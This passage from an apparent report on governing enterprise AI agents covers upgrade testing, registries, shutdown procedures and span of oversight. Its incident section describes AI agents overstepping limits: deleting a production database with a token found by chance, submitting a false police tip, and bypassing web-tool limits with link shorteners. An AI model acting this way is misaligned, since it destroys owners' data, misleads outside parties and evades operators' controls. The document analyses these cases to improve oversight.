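Suppose the old version handles 95 percent of cases correctly and the owner wants to know whether the new one has fallen to 93 percent. That sounds like a small drop, but it means 40 percent more errors. By the usual standards, the test should have at most a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one of this size. These standards give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the cases needed per version:

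*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07) / (0.95 − 0.93)² ≈ 2,200

Comparing the two versions takes about 4,400 cases in total. Salesforce's help agent, which has 45,000 conversations a week, would handle that many within a day, though the company would still have to find out which answers were right. An agent that handles 50 cases a week would need 88 weeks, which is longer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted.

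In a 60-day notice period, the smaller agent handles about 430 cases, or 215 per version. The smallest fall the owner can reliably detect with that many cases is from 95 percent correct to about 87 percent, which is more than twice as many errors. If the test finds no significant difference, the new version may still be noticeably worse. Starting at 1 percent of traffic is pointless because the new version would get one case every two weeks.

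Replaying old cases through both versions is much more efficient. The formula above assumes that each version gets different cases, so one may get harder cases than the other. When both get the same cases, only those where one version succeeds and the other fails affect the comparison. If the old version alone is right in 4 percent of cases and the new one alone in 2 percent, about 1,200 old cases are enough to detect the difference. This agent handles roughly that many in six months, so the firm may already have them on file. A clerk would have to judge only the cases where the two results differ, which are the 70 or so that only one version gets right and any that both get wrong in different ways.

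The saving depends on how often the versions disagree. If their errors are independent, the owner again needs about 2,200 cases, though each case is now used to test both versions.

The owner of a small agent can also have a person check every case for a while and correct errors before they do harm. At five minutes each, 50 cases a week take about four hours. These checks won't distinguish a 95 percent success rate from a 93 percent one any sooner. The owner should also test rare, expensive cases separately, such as past fraud attempts, because a success rate counts a wrong payment of €200,000 the same as one of €20.

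### What to review again

Even if a new model passes every test, it can make earlier decisions about an agent out of date. The owner set the agent's permissions after seeing how the old model used them, and a more capable model may find uses for a tool that the old one ignored. The manufacturer could lower the limit for payments without approval from €5,000 to €1,000 for the first month, then raise it again if the results are good.

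Escalation thresholds also need checking. If an agent hands every case below 80 percent confidence to a person, it will escalate fewer cases with a model that tends to report higher confidence. On Verint's own test questions, the old model responded that it could not answer 12 percent of the time, compared with only 3 percent for Qwen3-32B. The lower rate is an improvement if the extra answers are right, but staff also get fewer warnings that they need to look something up themselves.

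Past approvals raise a similar problem. The rules that let Claude Code run some commands without asking for permission, for example, presumably stay in force when the model changes, even if users wrote them with an earlier model in mind. A review board's approval for an agent to go live presumably also stands, unless the firm requires a new one when the model changes.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that a firm suspend an agent as soon as the provider of its model issues a new release, and reinstate it only after a new validation, with no exceptions for agents in the top two risk tiers. The paper argues that the firm's ordinary procedures for approving changes may miss the release because it doesn't count as a change inside the firm. Suspension makes sense if the provider has switched the model without the owner's agreement. If the agent still runs on a fixed version, suspending it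 achieves little, because the firm can test the new model while the old one keeps working.

There is little evidence that firms carry out such reviews. In Kim's sample, 4.5 percent of the change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, and 11 percent of the changes added a line of code that tests or checks something. More changes were probably tested, since developers can run tests without mentioning them. Fin checks whether a new version still escalates when it should, but its published account doesn't mention permissions. No published survey appears to cover whether firms review permissions or earlier approvals when a model changes. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* lists, among common mistakes, changing the model's name but forgetting to update tests, registries and lists of permitted models, which suggests that developers overlook even simpler things.

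## How Microsoft registers agents and shuts them down

Firms keep an agent registry, a list of their agents with the owner, permissions and status of each, so that they can find the agents they no longer need and shut them down. When a provider retires a model, the deadline forces firms to review every agent that runs on it, but no deadline prompts them to review an agent that has outlived its purpose. Such an agent can keep its login and nightly tasks for years, and firms can't shut it down if they don't know it exists.

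Microsoft sells a registry called Agent 365 and uses it for its own agents. It released the product in May 2026 at $15 per user per month, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026). A firm that licensed 2,000 employees would pay $360,000 a year, regardless of how many agents it ran. Nearly everything known about how Agent 365 works in practice comes from Microsoft, so the figures below are Microsoft's unless otherwise noted.

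### What the registry records

For each agent, the registry lists the owner, the tool used to build it, where it is available, its status, its intended users, its data sources and its permissions. Microsoft's delegated permissions let an agent act on behalf of a signed-in employee, while its application permissions let an agent work with nobody signed in, often across the whole organisation. The manufacturer's invoice agent would need application permissions to work at night. An administrator with little time should check agents with application permissions first.

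Many agents also have their own identities in the firm's directory, the system that holds employees' accounts. An agent uses its identity to obtain tokens, which give it temporary access to other systems. Because this identity is separate from employees' accounts, the firm can cut off the agent without locking out an employee.

Microsoft divides responsibility for an agent's identity between two roles. It says the sponsor answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether to keep it, while the owner handles setup and credentials. At the manufacturer, the head of accounts payable would be the sponsor and an engineer the owner. Every identity must have a sponsor, but an owner is optional.

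For agents from some outside platforms, the registry can also show what people asked the agent, what it did, which tools and other agents it called, and whether it succeeded, according to Microsoft (2026). "Succeeded" presumably means that the software ran without an error, so a payment to the wrong supplier could count as a success.

### How agents get into it

The registry automatically collects details from Microsoft's own tools for building agents. One of them, Copilot Studio, gives each new agent an identity before anyone has reviewed it, according to Simform, a consultancy that sells help with such projects. An abandoned draft keeps its identity until somebody deletes it. Identities also count towards the directory's size limit, which is 50,000 entries by default, or 300,000 for firms with a verified web domain. Once the directory is full, employees can't create new agents in Copilot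 Studio.

An agent can be in the registry without anyone having approved it. An administrator reviews an agent's description, data and tools when its maker wants to publish it to the organisation. Agents that employees share among themselves are also in the registry, in a separate category.

An administrator has to connect each outside platform to include its agents. For Amazon's service, Microsoft asks for a key to an account that can list, run and delete the firm's agents there. Anyone who stole that key could run or delete the agents. In November 2026 Microsoft announced connections without stored keys for some platforms. It is also giving Microsoft identities to agents from eleven outside platforms, including those of Salesforce, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and expects to finish in December.

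Registration can also be required for an agent to run. When Microsoft replaced an older registration system, it warned in *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026) that agents not registered again by 15 June 2026 would stop working. The agents most likely to miss that deadline were those that nobody looked after, including some that people still needed.

By mid-November, Microsoft's customers had registered more than 50 million agents. Simform reports that the number was already close to 40 million two months after launch. This speed suggests that the system mostly recorded agents that already existed.

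### Which agents it misses

Agents on employees' own computers are harder to find. *Manage And Monitor 40 Local AI Agents In Microsoft 365 Admin Centre* (Nair, 2026) explains that a firm can detect them only on Windows devices enrolled in Microsoft's device management service, and only after opting in to a preview. Agent 365 can detect the 23 programs listed in Nair's table but can block only seven of them. It can block Claude Code's extension for a popular code editor but not the separate Claude Code program, so an employee who finds the extension blocked could open the program instead.

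This method won't find an agent on a Mac, on an unenrolled laptop or in a program that isn't on the list. An agent that an engineer wrote as an ordinary program on a rented server would probably also be missing, unless the engineer registered it.

Strict rules can make the registry less complete. A firm can block all agent identities at once, but Microsoft warns that this may push teams towards older kinds of login that make agents harder to recognise, according to Simform. The registry would then show fewer agents even though just as many were running.

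### Microsoft's own agents

Microsoft's counts of its own agents are large but vague. *Microsoft Introduces Agent 365, And Things Just Got Very Interesting* (Howell) reports that around the time of the Agent 365 launch, Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna said the company had more than 130,000 agents and was adding tens of thousands a month. In April 2026, three members of Microsoft's IT organisation gave a figure of more than 500,000 in *How Microsoft Does IT* (Powers, Jangir and Johnson, 2026), but it combined agents with ordinary apps. By August the trade press was reporting "hundreds of thousands" of agents. Microsoft has about 200,000 employees, so it probably has at least as many agents as employees.

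There are too many agents to review by hand. Spending one minute on each of 300,000 agents would take one person 5,000 hours, or nearly three working years. Powers and colleagues describe a team that began with five part-time administrators and was to include two full-time ones.

Microsoft sorts agents by risk. It approves the safest automatically, publishes the next group while still reviewing them, holds riskier ones until the review is complete, and requires a special exception for the riskiest. An agent that only looks up documents usually needs no review, according to Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance*. If an agent can change data and its maker wants to offer it widely, Microsoft reviews it for security, privacy, accessibility and responsible use of AI.

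The rules for removing agents also depend on the type. Microsoft deletes an employee's personal agents when the employee leaves, while teams must confirm that they are still responsible for theirs. Generally, each agent must have two owners, at least one of them a full-time employee, and Microsoft deletes agents that have lost their owners or break the rules. It doesn't enforce ownership for the simplest agents, which have no files and can't take actions, because little can go wrong if someone else takes one over.

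In April Microsoft had not yet decided how to automate some of these deletions, and Powers and colleagues acknowledged "partial blind spots" in monitoring. They don't report how many agents the company has deleted, a number that would help show whether the rules work. Four months later the operating model was still unfinished. Garima Tiwari, a product manager, told Redmond Channel Partner that the technology had been easier than getting the IT, security and business teams to meet every week and make decisions from the same information.

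### How agents lose their owners

In Simform's example, a finance manager builds an agent in March to reconcile accounts, then resigns in September. Her employer disables her user account, but the agent keeps running with her as its sponsor.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens to an agent when its sponsor leaves. Simform reports that Microsoft's overview describes an automatic transfer to the sponsor's manager. But Microsoft also lists the transfer as a task that an administrator has to add to the firm's procedure for departing staff. According to Simform, this task works only if the directory names a manager for the person leaving. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without such a procedure, agents silently pass to someone else.

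Either version can leave an agent without real supervision. If the transfer fails, the sponsor is still the person who left, and if it happens without notice, the new sponsor may be a manager who has never heard of the agent. A firm can find out which applies by checking a few agents whose sponsors left recently and asking any new sponsors what those agents do.

Employees can also abandon agents without leaving the firm. When a project ends, its members move to other work, and each may assume that someone else shut down the agent. An employee who tries out an agent briefly may forget about it. In both cases the registry still lists a current employee as the owner, so a search for ownerless agents won't find them. The firm has to ask listed owners regularly whether they still need their agents, and assume that those who don't reply no longer do.

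An administrator who finds an ownerless agent can block it, delete it or, if it comes from one of two Microsoft tools, assign it a new owner. Microsoft says the new owner also gets the files that the previous owner uploaded, so the administrator should first check that the new owner is allowed to see them.

### When an agent goes unused

When a customer asked in March 2026 whether Agent 365 could notify an owner after an agent had gone unused for 30 days, Microsoft (2026) replied that it couldn't yet. *Microsoft offers free clean-up for inactive Agent IDs* (Bradley, 2026) describes a free policy, available by October, that notifies owners and sponsors after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent's identity after 90 days and deletes it after 455. Firms have to switch the policy on and can't change the intervals, but they can exempt particular agents. The policy is still a preview, and Microsoft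 doesn't recommend it for live work. Bradley recommends it anyway, once firms have checked for seasonal agents and agents without owners.

Suppose the manufacturer has an agent that prepares annual statements for suppliers and last ran on 10 January 2026. The policy would notify its owner on 11 March and disable it on 10 April. The agent would then fail to run when the next statements were due on 10 January 2027, three months before its deletion. An administrator or technical owner could restore it before the deletion, but the sponsor could not.

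The policy is less useful against forgotten agents that are still active. An agent that signs in every night to produce a report nobody reads presumably never counts as inactive. To find agents like this, the firm has to check whether anyone uses their output.

### Shutting down an agent, in order

BNY was still only planning a formal offboarding process for its digital employees in May 2026. For the manufacturer's invoice agent, such a process would have seven steps:

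1. Find what depends on the agent. Its activity record shows which tools and agents it calls, but the owner also needs to know what calls it. That means searching other agents' records and asking the staff who use its output. The search should cover a whole year, or it may miss work done only when the accounts close.
2. Stop new work. The owner redirects the mailbox that receives invoices and blocks employees from using the agent. Microsoft's block function isn't always enough. For agents built with two of its tools, SharePoint and Foundry, it affects only Copilot Chat, so they may keep working elsewhere.
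3. Finish or hand over open cases. The agent keeps its access for now, because an abrupt cut-off could leave a payment half prepared. A clerk takes over each unresolved dispute, along with the correspondence and anything the agent has promised the supplier.
4. Revoke its credentials. Once an administrator disables the identity, the agent can't get new tokens, according to *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026). Older tokens may work until they expire. Somebody must separately cancel passwords and keys for outside systems, such as a supplier's ordering site.
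5. Cancel its scheduled tasks. A task that remains will fail every night, and an engineer who notices the error may "repair" it by issuing a new password.
6. Keep the logs. The firm should also save the agent's instructions, its permissions and the name of its model, so that an auditor can later work out why it made a particular payment.
7. Delete or archive the stored data. In Microsoft's admin centre, deleting an agent built with its Agent Builder tool also permanently deletes the agent's files, so the firm has to copy anything it needs beforehand.

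In an emergency, such as an agent paying a fraudster, a firm revokes the agent's credentials first and deals with its half-finished work later. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* also describes how to disable a blueprint, the template behind a group of agent identities. This is quicker than disabling the agents one at a time, but it can also stop agents that are working properly.

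### When credentials outlive the agent

Suppose the manufacturer replaces its invoice agent and removes the old one from the registry, but forgets to cancel the old agent's nightly task and revoke its credentials. Both agents may then pay the same invoice, and the owner sees nothing wrong because they are watching only the new agent.

Even if the old agent has stopped, its password may remain in a settings file. Anyone who finds the file can prepare payments under the agent's name, and the activity will look routine in the logs. Rencore, which sells software for overseeing agents, points out that requests to review the agent's access will also go unanswered if they are sent to an owner or sponsor whose account is disabled.

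The best check is to try each of the agent's old credentials after the shutdown and confirm that it fails. If the firm deletes the agent's registry entry before this check, it loses its record of which credentials to try.

### Replacing many agents with fewer

Microsoft seems to have moved from hundreds of internal agents to fewer, more deeply integrated ones, according to a presentation by Hódy. Cowork may be one of these. It became Microsoft's most widely used agent within weeks and had 58,000 active users by August.

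Consolidating agents shortens the registry and leaves fewer agents that could end up without an owner. However, one agent that does the work of a hundred may need the permissions of all hundred, and a bad update affects everyone who uses it. The firm should therefore compare both the number of agents and what they can do before and after consolidation.

Goldman Sachs withdrew its coding agents from some of its staff in October but did not shut the agents down, so it still has to maintain and supervise them.

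### Do firms know what they run?

*Microsoft “leads” Gartner “AI Agent Management Platform” Magic Quadrant* (Quickenden, 2026) cites a figure from the research firm Gartner that fewer than 13 percent of organisations believe they have the right governance for agents. Gartner doesn't sell a registry, but it ranks the companies that do, and it places Microsoft among the leaders. The figure measures organisations' confidence in their governance rather than whether they know which agents they have. A firm may have a complete list of its agents but poor rules for them, or may feel confident because it has never looked for agents outside its registry.

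A firm can estimate how many agents its registry misses by making a second list from other evidence, such as network traffic and bills from model providers. Suppose the registry has 400 agents and the second list has 150, of which 90 are also in the registry. The registry then contains 60 percent of the agents on the second list. If it contains the same share of all agents, the total is

400 × 150 / 90 ≈ 667

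and about 267 are missing from the registry. Only 60 of those are on the second list, so the firm still has to find around 207.

The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't affect an agent's chance of being on the other. But an agent on a personal laptop with a free account may be on neither, so the true total is probably higher. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It costs far less than inspecting every computer, and a firm could repeat it each quarter to see whether its registry lists a growing share of its agents.

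## Incidents in which supervision failed

A registry can reveal agents that a firm has forgotten, but it would not have prevented the failures that drew the most attention in 2026, in which people had started the agents themselves and given them ordinary work. One agent deleted a small company's database, and another sent the police a false tip about a murder. Amazon had outages that its staff linked partly to AI tools, though the company disputes much of the press coverage.

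### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 a coding agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When its credentials did not work, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume held the live database. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single request to Railway removed both the database and the backups stored with it.

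The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The deletion probably happened on 24 April. Several reports date it to "Friday, April 25", but the 25th was a Saturday, and Crane wrote in an account posted that day that it had happened the previous afternoon.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane blames his suppliers' systems more than the model. Railway let one request erase a volume without confirmation, kept the backups on the same volume, and issued access tokens that worked in both the test and live environments. Railway had also been promoting coding agents to its customers, and Crane said he had used one just as the company encouraged.

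Most of what is known about the incident comes from Crane, who had an interest in blaming his suppliers rather than the way PocketOS stored its credentials. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, some of the details come from the agent, which Crane had asked to explain itself. The agent's account is weak evidence for the same reason that the rationales in BNY's logs are.

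Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, responded publicly and helped restore data within an hour of joining the discussion, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). The Verge also reports that PocketOS eventually got its data back, so Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* was too pessimistic in describing months of data as wiped out. If the repair really took only an hour, much of the outage was spent reaching somebody who could do it. A firm can prepare for that by agreeing an emergency contact with its hosting company in advance.

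### Where a limit or a person could have stopped it

The first opportunity to prevent the deletion came when the agent hit a credential error. A report reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) points out that the agent could have stopped and asked a person for help. But an agent that tries to work around errors is unlikely to ask. A rule enforced outside the agent, such as ending the session when a login fails twice, would be more dependable.

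The agent then found a working token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS could have kept its tokens in a separate store that releases only the one each task needs. Somebody had created this token to manage web addresses, and the company had not realised that it could also delete live data. Reviewing each token's intended purpose would not have revealed this. The only sure way to check whether a token can delete data is to try using it to delete a volume that nobody needs.

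Railway could have refused a request that came from test work but affected live data. It could also have asked for confirmation, but this helps only if a person sees the question, because an agent can type a volume's name when asked. A message to the owner's phone would be better, and delaying the deletion would be better still. If the hosting company keeps deleted data for seven days, the owner has that long, rather than nine seconds, to notice the mistake.

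A recent backup held by another company, under credentials the agent could not access, would have limited the loss to changes made since that backup, though it would not have stopped the deletion. PocketOS evidently had no such backup, since it had begun rebuilding records by hand.

Watching the agent would have achieved little, because a developer who saw the request go out would have had nine seconds to understand it and no way to cancel it. Before the manufacturer lets an agent test a new supplier database, it should remove every credential for the live database from the test computer and store a backup elsewhere, since neither measure relies on the agent behaving well or on anyone paying attention.

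### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about open murder cases. The form indicated that the sender might know something about one of the murders. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They later found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

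Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites: using basic software flaws to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data protected by a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's web tool. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

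Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The PocketOS agent's conduct also fits that description. The false tip looks more like the result of a badly specified task. An agent that invents tasks for random pages will eventually reach one where the obvious task is to submit a form, and its instructions apparently did not forbid that. Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the report.

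Such gaps are more dangerous when evaluation tasks are repeated. Anthropic runs each task hundreds or thousands of times, partly to catch rare behaviour. If it ran 200 tasks 500 times each on the live internet, and the agent submitted an unwanted form in one run in 10,000, ten organisations would receive one.

Anthropic judges that the cases it has found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than earlier incidents in which Claude gained access to outside systems during security tests. The tip did have little impact, but this was because the police's handling of tips kept it from detectives, not because of anything Anthropic had done. A more convincing tip might have reached detectives and wasted hours of their time, or given a family false hope.

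The Philadelphia police said in a statement that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must "prevent their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement".

### Why it took 81 days

Eighty-one days passed between the tip and the call to the police. Apparently no alert reached anyone at Anthropic when the form was sent. The company found most of the cases later, by reviewing transcripts of what its agents had done. According to Park, the review began in July with security tests that should have had no internet access, then moved to tests that were deliberately given access. Anthropic looked for more incidents as serious as the earlier ones before it turned to milder cases, such as a false tip.

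There were also a great many transcripts to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 481 million, from which a first stage selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. One person spending a minute on each of those would need about 85 working years. The scan found no other cases as serious as the break-ins. A false tip is less serious than a break-in, so the scan could have included the July run without bringing the tip to anyone's attention.

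Starting with the most dangerous cases was sensible, but relying on a later review caused the delay. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, takes the discoveries as evidence that Anthropic did not know well enough what its software was doing in real time. That criticism seems right for the tip, because an agent was acting on other people's websites and Anthropic learned what it had done from old records.

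Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a real-time alarm that the company has added. It detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The alarm probably would not have caught the tip, because this agent was supposed to visit web pages and could fill in a form without escaping from anything. Holding every completed form until a person had seen it, or blocking forms altogether, would have been simpler and worked better.

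The 81 days include both the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it then took to tell the police. A firm can promise to notify the people affected within, say, three days of finding a mistake, even if it can't promise to find every mistake quickly, and it has to make someone responsible for notifying them.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. The suspension makes it harder to compare Anthropic's models with others, because developers normally run public tests of web search on the live internet and Anthropic needs to run them the same way. Practice on random pages is easier to make safe, since the forms on a saved copy of a page can be disconnected from the real site. The suspension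 covers only evaluations, although some of the reported cases came from Anthropic's internal use of Claude.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In early March 2026 Amazon's shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours. Customers couldn't complete purchases or see prices. Amazon attributed the outage to an erroneous code deployment, according to the Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, asked engineers to attend a normally optional weekly meeting to discuss this and other recent problems.

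The briefing note for that meeting, seen by the newspaper, described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each one affected many systems or customers. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors and mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Treadwell added that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

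An Amazon spokesperson, however, told Fortune (2026) that the meeting was a regular one, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. The company also denied that junior and mid-level engineers need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. According to a second Fortune article (2026), CNBC also saw the documents and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

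Some of this is compatible, because an outage can be related to AI without involving AI-written code, for example if an engineer follows bad advice from an AI tool. The sign-off rule is harder to reconcile. Treadwell may have announced a rule that Amazon later dropped, or one that applied only to part of its retail business. There is good evidence that a senior executive announced the rule, but not that it took effect, so it can't be counted as a tested remedy.

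The agent's role is clearer in an earlier outage. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), let the company's coding tool Kiro make changes. Kiro deleted and recreated an environment, which led to a 13-hour outage, according to eWeek's *Amazon’s AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website*. Amazon has called this "user error". PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* reports Amazon's claim that the two AWS outages that month were "extremely limited". One affected a single service in parts of mainland China, and the other apparently affected nothing that customers would see.

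Amazon tends to describe such outages as access problems rather than AI problems. That may well be accurate, but it is a weak defence of how the company supervised the tool. If engineers can give an agent enough access to delete an environment that customers depend on, the firm has to limit that access, whoever made the mistake.

Senior sign-off would also take a lot of senior engineers' time. If one of them reviewed five AI-assisted changes a day from each of six colleagues, at 15 minutes per change, the reviews would take seven and a half hours a day. PC Gamer reports that Amazon has laid off more than 30,000 employees since October 2025. Many of them were presumably not engineers, but the cuts can't have made reviewers easier to find. Engineers under pressure might also stop saying they had used AI. A firm could avoid this by requiring sign-off for any change that could take down the checkout,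 whether a person or an agent wrote it.

### Permissions, alerts, owners and reversals

The March outage is too poorly documented to compare with the others, but the remaining three incidents can be set side by side:

| | PocketOS | Police tip | AWS, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the permission too wide? | Yes. A token for web addresses could delete live data | Yes. The agent could submit real forms | Probably. Amazon describes an access problem |
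| Was there an alert? | None reported before the deletion | Apparently not. A later review found the tip | Not disclosed |
| Did a named person own the agent? | In effect, Crane | Not disclosed | Not disclosed, but engineers had let it act |
| Could the firm undo the action? | Not alone. Railway helped recover the data | No, but the tip never reached detectives | Service returned after 13 hours |

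These incidents most clearly share excessive permissions. In each case, the agent could do something its task did not require, and nobody had to approve the action separately. The PocketOS agent only needed to change a test system, and the Haiku agent could have practised on forms without sending them.

Ownership made less difference than a firm might expect. People had recently started all three agents and presumably knew what they were for, whereas the agents at risk in Microsoft's registry keep running after their owners have left. A named owner would have mattered more once something went wrong, as the person who gets the alert, calls the hosting company or notifies the police.

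An alert would have been most useful for the false tip. PocketOS's customers could tell within hours that something was wrong because their software had stopped working. A false tip causes no outage, so without an alert it can stay unnoticed in a database for months. A wrong message from the manufacturer to a supplier could also go unnoticed, because the supplier may believe it.

The harm depended most on whether the firm could reverse the action. PocketOS got its data back because its hosting company could still recover it, which Crane evidently did not know when he began rebuilding by hand. A firm should rehearse recovery to find out which of its agents' actions it can reverse, for instance by deleting a test database and timing the restore.

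These incidents can't show how often agents cause such damage. They became public because a founder wrote about one, a newspaper obtained documents about another, and Anthropic chose to search its records and publish the results, while companies that never search have no such results to publish.

### What a human approver would have caught

An approver who saw the murder site and the text of the form would almost certainly have stopped the police tip, even without technical knowledge. But over many runs, a person who had to approve thousands of harmless forms might approve the harmful one too, so it makes more sense to block all real submissions in a test like this.

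Whether human approval would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS depends on what the request showed. Nearly any developer would have refused a request to "delete the live database and all its backups", but might have taken a command showing only a volume ID for part of the test work. The company did not know that the token could delete live data, so the approver could easily have made the same mistake as the agent. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

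A second engineer would probably have questioned Kiro's plan to delete an environment if the deletion had needed its own approval, since such requests are rare and easy to recognise. But the engineers had already given the tool general permission to make changes, which didn't require anyone to review what it did next.

It is much less clear that a senior engineer would have prevented the six-hour outage in March. Some faulty changes look correct to a reviewer and fail only when millions of customers use them. Releasing a change to 1 percent of customers first can expose such a fault even if reviewers miss it.

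Approvers would have been least likely to catch Claude's smaller workarounds. A request to open a shortened link looks like any other request to visit a website. To refuse it, the approver would have had to know that the web tool had a limit and that the short link bypassed it.

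## How many agents one person can supervise

An approver can stop a bad action only if they have time to review it, which depends partly on how many agents they supervise. Managers call the number of subordinates per supervisor the span of control, and people have been trying to calculate the right one since the 1930s. Their formulas also work for agents, as long as the firm clearly defines what it is counting.

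### The search for a fixed number

In 1933 the management consultant V. A. Graicunas argued that each extra subordinate adds more work than the last, because a manager also has to keep track of how subordinates deal with one another. For *n* subordinates, he counted *n* direct relationships with the manager, *n*(*n* − 1) between individual subordinates, and *n*(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) between the manager and groups of them. The total is

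*n*(2ⁿ⁻¹ + *n* − 1)

Five subordinates make 100 relationships and six make 222. Graicunas concluded that a manager should have no more than four or five.

But his formula counts possible relationships, and most of them take up no time. For Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents, it gives a number with more than 300 digits, yet that team finished its proof without a researcher directing it. The agents exchanged notes through a shared database, so nobody had to follow what each pair or group was doing.

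The economist Herbert Simon objected in 1946 that the advice to keep spans narrow contradicts other popular advice, to keep the number of layers small. A firm with narrow spans needs more layers of managers, and every question has to pass through more of them. Simon thought a firm had to weigh narrower spans against fewer layers in each case.

Joan Woodward studied about 100 manufacturing firms in south-east England in the 1950s and found that the number of people each supervisor managed varied with the type of production. Factory-floor supervisors had nearly 50 subordinates on average in mass production, about half as many in firms that made single items or small batches, and fewer still in plants that ran continuously, such as refineries. A firm should expect the number of agents one person can supervise to differ similarly between agents that match invoices and agents that negotiate contracts.

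### Counting the questions that reach a manager

Luis Garicano's model, published in 2000, measures a manager's time instead of relationships. Workers solve the common problems themselves and pass the rest up to someone who knows more. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) explains that this saves money because only a few people have to learn to solve the rare problems.

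Suppose each worker meets one problem per period. If workers solve a share *F* of their problems and each question takes a share *h* of the manager's period, then *n* workers take up *hn*(1 − *F*) of the manager's time. This can't be more than the whole period, so the largest possible span is

*n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *F*))

If the manufacturer's invoice agents each finish an invoice every 15 minutes and a clerk needs three minutes to answer a question, *h* is 0.2. One clerk can then supervise 100 agents if they escalate 5 percent of invoices, or 500 if they escalate 1 percent. In both cases the clerk answers 20 questions an hour, which leaves no time for a break.

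The model assumes that *h* is less than 1, which is reasonable for human workers because explaining the answer usually takes less time than doing the job. But an agent may do the job faster than a person can answer. If each agent needed only one minute per invoice, *h* would be 3, and the span at 5 percent escalations would fall from 100 agents to fewer than seven. The clerk would still cover 400 invoices an hour, so the number of cases per supervisor is a better guide than the number of agents. In the related model in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), automating the workers' tasks at first narrows the best span and later widens it.

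### Agents that do not know they need help

In Garicano's model, workers know when they can't solve a problem, even if they don't know who can. AI agents often don't recognize when a problem is beyond them, as Anthropic's vending experiment showed.

Suppose 5 percent of the invoices are too hard for the agents, but the agents recognise only a fifth of these. They then escalate 1 percent of all invoices, and the formula gives a span of 500, the same as for agents that can solve 99 percent. But 80 of the 2,000 invoices processed each hour now go wrong without anyone noticing. A falling escalation rate therefore justifies a wider span only if somebody has checked the cases the agents did not escalate.

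If the clerk re-checks 2 percent of the other invoices, at three minutes each, the span drops from 500 agents to about 168. Those agents make about 27 undetected errors an hour, of which the clerk finds roughly one every two hours.

The owner could instead tell the agents to escalate more readily, but *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds that if reviewers tire, escalating everything is less safe than escalating somewhat less. Suppose agents propose 500 actions a day, ten of them dangerous. A reviewer who sees only the 20 most suspicious actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, and catches 90 percent of those eight stops about seven. If the reviewer has to read all 500 and catches only 30 percent of the dangerous ones, three are stopped. The paper's result comes from a model, not observations of reviewers, though the fall in Anthropic's testers' catch rate from 17 to 5 percent is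 consistent with it.

### Fan-out

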